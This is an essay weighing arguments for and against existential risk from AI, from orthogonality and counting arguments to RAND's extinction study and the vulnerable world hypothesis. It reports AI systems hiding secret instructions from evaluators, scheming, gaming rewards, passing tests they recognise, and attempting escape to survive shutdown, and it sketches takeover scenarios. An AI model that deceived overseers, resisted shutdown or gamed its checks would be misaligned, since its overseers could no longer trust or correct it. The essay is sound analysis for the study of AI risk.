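Others think the fear projects human ambition onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals try to dominate one another. Steven Pinker similarly argues that intelligence and the desire for power are separate traits that happen to occur together in humans.

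Another objection is that a truly intelligent system would see that a destructive goal is foolish. Pinker calls a machine that turned people into paperclips "artificially stupid", according to ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen says that people who warn of AI catastrophe contradict themselves by imagining an AI smart enough to evade every control, make its own chips and manipulate people, yet so stupid that all it wants is paperclips.

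Finally, people could decline to build such a single-minded system. Pinker thinks no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and then give it power.

Two of these doubts conflict. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence provides "merely the means" to achieve a goal, a line quoted in Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*. If so, a brilliant system needn't want to conquer anybody, but it also needn't see anything wrong with making paperclips. Andreessen holds both doubts. His interviewer, who mostly agreed with him, asked whether he was also separating intelligence from motives, since he expects a superintelligent machine with no drive of its own. Andreessen replied by comparing his opponents' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which doesn't answer the question.

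### Brilliant and single-minded

LeCun and Zador's view is close to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. For example, Stockfish, the strongest chess program, searches for moves that lead to a win. Programmers have adapted it to a variant of chess in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins, and it is very good at losing them. The adapted program looks ahead in much the same way as the original but has a different goal, and looking further ahead would not change that goal.

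The orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who think a brilliant system would reject a foolish goal. A system can judge a goal foolish only by something else it cares about, and a system that cared only about paperclips would have nothing else to judge by. A critic can reply that the chess program Stockfish is too narrow to reflect on anything. Some philosophers think that any rational being who understood moral truths would be moved by them, and if they are right, the thesis is false for minds that are general enough. They may be right, but relying on this would be risky, since very clever people have done terrible things.

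Orthogonality concerns only whether a paperclip maximiser is possible, so it doesn't answer Pinker's claim that nobody would build one. The usual answer is that nobody has to intend to build one. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and training can produce a goal that only resembles the intended one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes several small cases. In one, an agent earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

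### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Andreessen's charge of contradiction does apply to some older stories, in which a machine takes its orders too literally. In one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and explained why. Andreessen made a similar point in 2023, saying that chatbots were already very good at moral reasoning.

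It is hard to believe that a highly intelligent AI would misunderstand a simple request, but the argument for danger doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. An AI could understand what people want without sharing their goals. A swindler, for example, has to know exactly what the victim hopes for, but doesn't intend to provide it. Similarly, people know that natural selection favoured whatever spread their ancestors' genes, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have missed the point. According to *The Problem*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI system can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having human values.

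GPT-4o's answer shows that it can explain why infecting everyone would be wrong. The answer is weaker evidence of what the model would do, because answering correctly in a chat doesn't require the model to give anything up. A better test is whether a model behaves well when cheating would be an easy way to finish a task.

Early writers worried that programmers would have to write out human values as a list of rules and would leave out something important. Language models have learned most of what belongs on that list from human writing. This knowledge is valuable, but developers still have to make sure the models act on it.

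### Survival without a survival instinct

One reply to the claim that AI lacks evolved drives is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and influence are useful for most goals. As Soares said on the podcast Making Sense, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." A machine that plans ahead can work this out without fearing death. MIRI adds that a person who gets in the machine's way, or tries to give it a different goal, is an obstacle just as a wall would be. In this argument, having a goal means only that a system keeps steering towards some outcome whatever happens, as the chess program Stockfish does against any opponent. The system doesn't have to be alive or feel anything, which answers Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

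The coffee example is less effective against Boudry's argument. A machine that only has to fetch one cup of coffee has a reason to keep running for the next five minutes, but no reason to protect itself for years. Katja Grace similarly points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game earning money for chess lessons. An AI would need goals that reach far into the future to be dangerous in this way.

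Geoffrey Hinton has said of AI models that "they want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the kind of test behind such remarks. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email saying that the company no longer cared about renewable energy and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see the need to survive. The test supports this reply better than it supports his original remark, because an escape attempt would show that a chatbot can seek survival in order to pursue an assigned goal, without showing that it has an innate wish to live.

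Thorstad thinks people conflate three claims about power. The first, which he accepts, is that power would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore seek power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe depends on, is the much stronger claim that they will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

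This develops Svarc's point about the father who needs some money but not all of it. The weakness in both examples is that they involve people who already have scruples. The two sides dispute whether AI systems will have scruples, and whether those scruples will hold when a great deal of power is available. But Thorstad is right that slight misalignment isn't enough to make a system dangerous, since a system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but safe.

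### Do capable systems have to be relentless?

Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that advanced AI has to be one. No physical system can do all the necessary calculations, so real systems only approximate a maximiser, some much more closely than others. For example, an ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. At the far extreme, Grace imagines one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

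She thinks systems could be useful without going nearly this far. An AI system that worked for Walmart might forecast demand and plan strategy without ever looking for a way to manipulate everyone's brains. The market might even favour such restraint, because a system that does damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong is a bad product. Employers, similarly, often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in ways nobody expected.

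Soares replied on Twitter that limited systems of this kind can exist but won't matter. MIRI's paper argues that long projects keep running into unforeseen obstacles, so a system can finish them only if it keeps finding ways around them. A company that wants AI to run a year-long project will therefore get a persistent system whether it asked for one or not. One commenter on Grace's essay added that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build a ruthless version. The restrained systems would then have to stop it, and it is awkward to claim both that they are safe because they don't plan ruthlessly and that they will outplan a system that does.

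Each side has been partly right since 2022. Companies now sell agents that work on their own for many hours, as one would expect from MIRI's argument. Grace had thought demand might stay mostly with systems that turn an input into an output, like the early GPT models. But today's agents mostly resemble Grace's Walmart planner. They keep at a task until they finish it or fail, and so far this persistence has not come with a general desire for control. However, the longest of these tasks would take a person only a few days, so nobody yet knows whether this will hold for projects that last for years.

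### How wrong would the goals have to be?

Even a relentless system would be harmless if its goals were close enough to human values. Grace doubts that the match would have to be perfect, because people's own values differ and most people can accept a future shaped partly by strangers. Nobody knows how close the match would need to be.

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a designer forgot to include boredom, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory may make that mistake, but an image generator that has learned from many photographs almost never does, and the mistakes it does make are small. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, Grace thinks they might carry out her values better than she does. She makes an important exception for a system that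 understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values, because its real values could be almost anything.

Soares answered that he would be impressed when the most face-like image an AI could find looked human. Commenters argued about whether this was a fair test. An image generator asked for a typical face produces a normal one, but a program that searches for the image that scores highest on a face detector may find something grotesque that exploits the detector's mistakes. A system that searched for the plan with the highest score for human welfare could similarly pick one that its training had led it to rate far too highly. People are much better at recognising faces than at recognising a good future, so they might not notice the error.

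One commenter replied that real agents don't choose this way. Somebody who wants friends, for example, doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendship. If that is also true of AI, small errors in its values will usually stay small. Slightly wrong values are therefore probably tolerable in a system that doesn't search hard for extreme solutions and much more dangerous in one that does, so Grace's two doubts support each other.

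Soares also argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in a weak AI system can become large ones once it is smarter. He compares this to human evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once guided them to nourishing food, but it misleads them now that they can manufacture sweets. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of alien preferences on this analogy rather than on evidence. The analogy also leaves out that developers can look for such faults and retrain the system, whereas natural selection does not plan corrections.

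### Counting possible goals

Another reason to expect bad goals is that there are so many of them. In a counting argument, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* defines it, a space of possibilities contains many more of one kind than of another, so we should expect the more common kind unless we have a good reason to expect the rarer one. Goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of all possible goals, so a superintelligence will probably have one of the others.

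Carlsmith used a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. It holds that almost any goal could give a system a reason to scheme, so there are many more possible schemers than honest systems. Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Far more ways of fitting a set of training examples fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually do well on new ones because training doesn't choose among the possibilities at random.

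Suppose a million different goals would each make an AI behave well in training, but only 1,000 of them are safe. If training is equally likely to produce any of the million, the chance of a safe goal is 0.1%. If each safe goal is instead 10,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance rises to about 91%. We can therefore conclude very little from the number of bad goals until somebody estimates which goals training favours.

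Defenders of the counting argument answer that networks do well on new examples partly because engineers worked hard to find methods that achieve this, and could measure their progress by testing the networks on examples held back from training. Engineers have had much less practice at preventing scheming, and a schemer would try to pass tests for scheming.

Alexander Turner and colleagues used a more careful kind of counting in 2021 to prove theorems about power, which Thorstad examines in detail. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

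power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × the average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onward, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and *γ* is how much the agent values later rewards. The average covers all the goals the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, states that leave more options open give at least as much power as states that leave fewer. Choosing those states also tends to be the best policy.

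In a simplified case, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and reach any one of nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be its favourite, it will switch itself off only 10% of the time.

In reply, Thorstad replaces the agent's single off state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 81 states, the same calculation predicts that the agent will choose it 90% of the time. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

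Thorstad also notes that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will gather resources at others' expense. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. These objections show that nobody has proved that AI will seek catastrophic power, but they don't settle what training produces, which people can learn only by studying trained models.

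### How models have behaved so far

When an interviewer asked Andreessen in 2023 what would change his mind, he replied by asking whether AI systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of Earth. More than a billion people now use AI, and nothing like that has happened. Models usually do roughly what people ask.

Training has also become more ambitious. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which replaces a list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. A model that understands the reasons may behave better in situations its training never covered, but it might not act on them.

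Researchers are getting better at looking inside models, which should make it easier to search for hidden motives. But according to MIRI, Neel Nanda, who led this work at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from such progress that existential risk won't be an issue.

The more worrying evidence comes from experiments on deception. MIRI describes *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024. Researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and it kept them secret when they evaluated it. It also tried, badly, to work out when lying to its evaluators would make its release more likely. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found similar behavior in o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

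The experiment by Anthropic's researchers shows that a model may be able to conceal an aim from the people testing it. It doesn't show that ordinary training would give a model a hidden aim, because the researchers planted the secret instructions themselves.

The model schemed clumsily, which can give sceptics some reassurance. MIRI thinks this reassurance is premature because the first systems to try scheming are bound to be bad at it, and it expects AI to get better at deception as it becomes more capable.

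A system that resisted changes to its goals would be especially hard to correct. Developers fix a model's faults mainly by training it further, so a model that could reliably protect its values from training could also keep the faulty ones.

### When a system knows more than its overseers

People discovered all of this in models they could still catch. Good behaviour is harder to interpret in a system more capable than the people testing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 7%. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 98% of the time, the probability stays at about 20%, and repeating the test would hardly help.

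Reading a model's reasoning might reveal what a test misses. But MIRI warns that training models not to have suspicious thoughts may only hide those thoughts. Bad behavior by present models is also uncertain evidence. A model that deceives its testers may only be following instructions or imitating something it has read, and a more capable system might be better at keeping to its principles.

Steven Byrnes has another reason for thinking that the behaviour of today's models, whether good or deceptive, is a poor guide to how a superintelligent AI would behave. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, and he thinks it will be much more prone to scheming. He estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance disagree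 and expect a continuous path from language models to superintelligence.

Some AI systems can already do things that mathematicians can't, but mathematicians can check a finished proof step by step, so they don't have to trust the system that wrote it. Nobody has a comparable way to check a system's motives. If a more capable system proposed a plan for running a power grid or an army, its overseers might understand every step and still not know what the system would do once it was in charge.

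## Could a disaster kill everyone, and does the argument need it to?

A hostile AI system in charge of a power grid or an army could do enormous harm, but killing every human would be much harder. Most of the public argument since September 2026 has been about whether AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon warned that AI "could kill us all". A month later, the science writer Philip Ball dismissed the threat to humanity in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* as a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. This focus could lead a reader to conclude that if AI can't kill everyone, there is no existential risk.

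### Four outcomes

That conclusion runs together several outcomes, and someone who predicts one of them has different things to explain from someone who predicts another.

| Outcome | Who is left | Is it existential? | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disaster | Most people | No | How AI could do so much damage |
| Collapse of civilisation | Possibly many millions | Only if nobody can ever rebuild | Why the survivors could not recover |
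| Permanent loss of human control | Possibly everyone | Yes, under the broad definition | Why people could never take power back |
| Extinction | Nobody | Yes | How the harm would reach every last group of people |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw much the same distinctions and point out that people who avoid one of these outcomes may still suffer another. Critics of the extinction claim often accept the milder outcomes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, rejects the extinction claim but expects AI to cause deaths and wants much stricter regulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

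Suppose someone gives existential catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks a fifth of that comes from extinction. If they then learn that AI could never kill everyone, their estimate might stay at 5% rather than fall to 4%, because a takeover could still leave the survivors permanently powerless.

### Why extinction is hard

Species that live in many habitats are hard to wipe out. Brown bears and red foxes have huge ranges and aren't endangered, unlike pandas and polar bears, which have small ranges. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?* points out that humans have the largest range of any mammal. They live in deserts, tundra and rainforest, and on remote islands.

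To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everybody in all these places and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review. The review adds that people would also have to fail to understand the threat in time to respond. It still allows that some possible disasters are currently too large for people to avoid or defend against.

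The arithmetic supports the sceptics. A disaster that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. But recovery would also depend on where the survivors were. If the 800,000 were spread evenly across the population, a city of 50,000 would have five of them, who might not find one another or know how to grow food. They would have a better chance if they lived together in places that the disaster had missed.

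### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most direct study of the question in 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI system might exploit three familiar dangers. They didn't ask whether it would want to kill everyone, and they counted only extinction, not the collapse of society.

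| Danger | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Most likely not | People are too spread out, and some farmland would stay usable |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly, but with great difficulty | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not through ordinary warming, though a deliberate and far more extreme change might do it | The system would have to evade international monitoring |

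So the hypothesis didn't fully survive. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that it is not absurd to say AI could do it. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need all four of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
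- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Vermeer thinks somebody could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

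Studying the dangers separately may make extinction look harder than it is, because people who survived one disaster might be too weak to survive another. An attempt that failed to kill everyone could still be terrible. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to do so and gave it enough access to critical systems and enough power to make decisions.

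In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* was slightly less sceptical. It listed 17 grave threats to health this century and judged that only two, nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the commission thought extinction unlikely in both cases. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter before 2100.

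The commission's and RAND's conclusions about nuclear war, "most likely not" and "a non-zero risk", are compatible, though they seem to conflict. The commission's figures are not new evidence about AI. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the commission had no historical record to work from, so it reused the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which AI specialists had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%.

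### Marcus's missing step

Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) replied to Coxon's television interview with Anderson Cooper in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks, believes that people at the AI companies are sincere, and expects superintelligence eventually. For the sake of argument, he supposes that it has arrived, that it wants to take over and that nobody can unplug it. Even then, he argues, someone must explain how that motive and intelligence would lead to human extinction, and he has never seen anyone do this with any sophistication.

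He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He thinks people who predict doom constantly underestimate humanity and imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing even the basics of how wars work. Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* and, like Benthall, doubts that the worried insiders know enough about the relevant fields.

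Marcus is right that a motive and a high intelligence don't add up to a dead species. The RAND team comes closest to supplying the missing step, and RAND does know about war. Its answer was that the step is very difficult but perhaps possible, which is bad for anyone who treats extinction as the obvious result of a takeover. It is also bad for anyone who calls extinction a fantasy. (Some of the vagueness that annoys Marcus is deliberate, since a complete account of how to kill everyone would itself be dangerous.)

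Marcus's objection is strongest against the claim in his title, that AI will kill everybody by 2030, and much weaker against a loss of control. He also argues that talk of doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that helping them could be among humanity's gravest mistakes. If a few companies gained that kind of power permanently, most people would have lost control of their future even if no machine rebelled.

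### An adversary that keeps trying

An asteroid hits once, and the survivors can start to rebuild, whereas a hostile AI system could look for survivors and attack them again. If each attack killed 90% of the people still alive, seven attacks would reduce 8 billion people to 800, even though no single attack came close to killing everyone.

Later attacks would probably work less well than the first, because the survivors would be the hardest people to find. The attacker would also have to keep running without human workers, which is why the RAND team's list includes the ability to do so. AI systems in 2026 still depend on people, so for now a persistent attacker would probably destroy itself before it killed everyone.

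### Extinction without an attack

Many believers in the danger reject the first item on RAND's list, an aim of causing extinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* quotes an older version, in which the AI neither hates nor loves people but has another use for their atoms. Humans have ended many species in a similar way, by turning forests into farms with little thought for the animals.

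Rising energy use is one way this could happen to people. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an automated economy started at humanity's present level and doubled its energy use every year, in less than 13 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Well before then, the Earth would become too hot for people on any continent, without anyone needing to design a weapon.

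This growth could happen only if people were already unable to stop it. The argument therefore explains why people might die after a takeover, but not how the takeover would succeed.

A sceptic can also reply that an AI system would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that cared about humans even slightly could leave the planet alone and build elsewhere. But its first factories would be on Earth, and a system that didn't care at all would have no reason to accept even a short delay to protect people. Whether people survived would then depend on whether training had given the system any concern for them.

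One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, combines growth with an attack. The AI builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, then decides they are in the way and kills them. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage under the heading "Really? Really?" and distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. A reader who shares his disbelief may be reacting mainly to the speed. If the construction took fifty years, it would look more like what people have done to other animals' habitats.

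### Control without a death toll

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, answered the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. Once an AI system had control, the group argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period it chose.

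One commenter objected that this reply unfairly changes the question, because RAND had chosen to study only extinction. The objection is partly fair, since Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger both spoke of killing all humans, and people who make that claim can't object when somebody tests it. But the reply is right that RAND's result doesn't show how hard it would be to take control, which requires far fewer deaths.

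The Dutch example also has weaknesses. The count leaves out the soldiers who had died in the preceding days. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and a rogue AI system would not have an army at the start. The occupation ended after five years, when the Allies defeated Germany, so the example shows that a ruler can gain control with relatively few deaths, but not that the control will last.

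Short of extinction, an existential catastrophe requires permanent control, which no human ruler has ever managed. Dictators die, their followers quarrel and other countries intervene. An AI system wouldn't age, could keep identical copies of itself and might have no foreign enemies left, so several of the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall would be absent. People might still escape if its machinery broke down or rival systems came into conflict. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain why neither would happen over centuries, just as anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how even the last people on remote islands would die.

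People also disagree about how bad such a future would be. Some, including Cappelen and colleagues, count a comfortable life under machines as a kind of survival, while others would see it as the end of everything they valued about being human. But a sceptic can't dismiss the scenario just by pointing out that people would still be alive.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All of these scenarios give the harmful decision to an AI system. In 2019 Nick Bostrom described a danger that needs no such system. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives Bostrom's definition of that condition, which has three parts:

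- Governments can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when their own security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but before physicists understood the subject, nobody could have known that a bomb would be so hard to build. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky, because if physicists had discovered an easy method in the 1930s, any angry person with a workshop might have been able to destroy a city.

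Nielsen calls a cheap and simple way to cause such destruction a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, and he imagines a planet whose inhabitants are in the same position. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has seen a fire, and the idea of one would sound absurd to them. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who learned how to light the sand could burn the whole surface of the planet. The inhabitants lack only the knowledge of how to do this, and they would have no warning that it was dangerous.

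Nielsen argues that such a recipe could exist on Earth even though it hasn't arisen naturally in billions of years. In his view, natural processes produce combinations at random and have produced only a tiny share of them, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones.

The number of people able to use a recipe matters as much as their intentions. Suppose one person in ten million would try to destroy civilisation in a given year if they had the means, and that any attempt would succeed. If 1,000 people have the means, the yearly risk is 0.01%. Even if people become no more malicious, the risk rises to about 10% when a million people have the means, and to nearly 100% when 100 million do.

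Such people do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and later tried to cause one, killing dozens of people. Nielsen worries that AI would give similar groups the competence Aum lacked.

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything so destructive, even if they go on governing themselves as they do now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life. He now thinks the question is open, and that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the world is not vulnerable.

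### The power that AI confers

In a 2025 talk Nielsen applied this to AI. He argued that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wielded it. Most discussion is about whether machines will escape human control. People are used to controlling their technology and find it hard to believe they could lose that control, so they reject the idea of a rogue machine and then often dismiss existential risk altogether. On Nielsen's account they have rejected only one version of the danger, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still help its owner find a recipe for ruin.

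Companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts this would protect people for long. Armies are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous truths, and some idealists will object to any restriction on knowledge. Other people can copy the methods for building a safe model and leave out the safeguards. Unless one organisation dominated everyone else, which would be frightening in a different way, several groups would have superintelligent systems that served conflicting purposes.

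Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He argues that training ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, an alignment technique, made it polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and that its success helped start the race towards superintelligence. He would rather see effort go into institutions and defences outside the companies.

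This conclusion goes further than his argument supports. If a rogue system is also a real possibility, somebody has to prevent it, and good institutions would be little use against a superintelligence that nobody could control. Nielsen grants that control may be helpful and desirable. His stronger point is that it isn't enough, which is a problem for sceptics whose only objection is that machines have no wish to harm anyone.

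### Is this still about AI?

If the danger is power in general, a critic can say that the argument is about science and technology rather than AI in particular. Nielsen agrees that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not specifically about AI. But he answers that superintelligence would speed up science and technology, so people might quickly find dangerous recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover or never been found. It would also let people with little money or training use them.

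His concession means the argument no longer depends on strange claims about what machines want. It now depends on the claims that a recipe for ruin exists and that AI would find it before anyone had a defence. There is no direct evidence for the first claim. The second is open to the objection that discoveries need slow experiments and that defenders would have AI too. The comparison with past technologies also becomes fairer, because the argument is now about inventions in general, and humanity has survived all of its inventions so far.

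Nielsen himself considers a version of that last reply. If people in 5000 BCE had imagined everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected ruin. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He accepts that better government made a great difference, but thinks it foolish to assume that it will improve fast enough this time. Those earlier improvements took thousands of years, and a superintelligence might leave only a few years for new ones.
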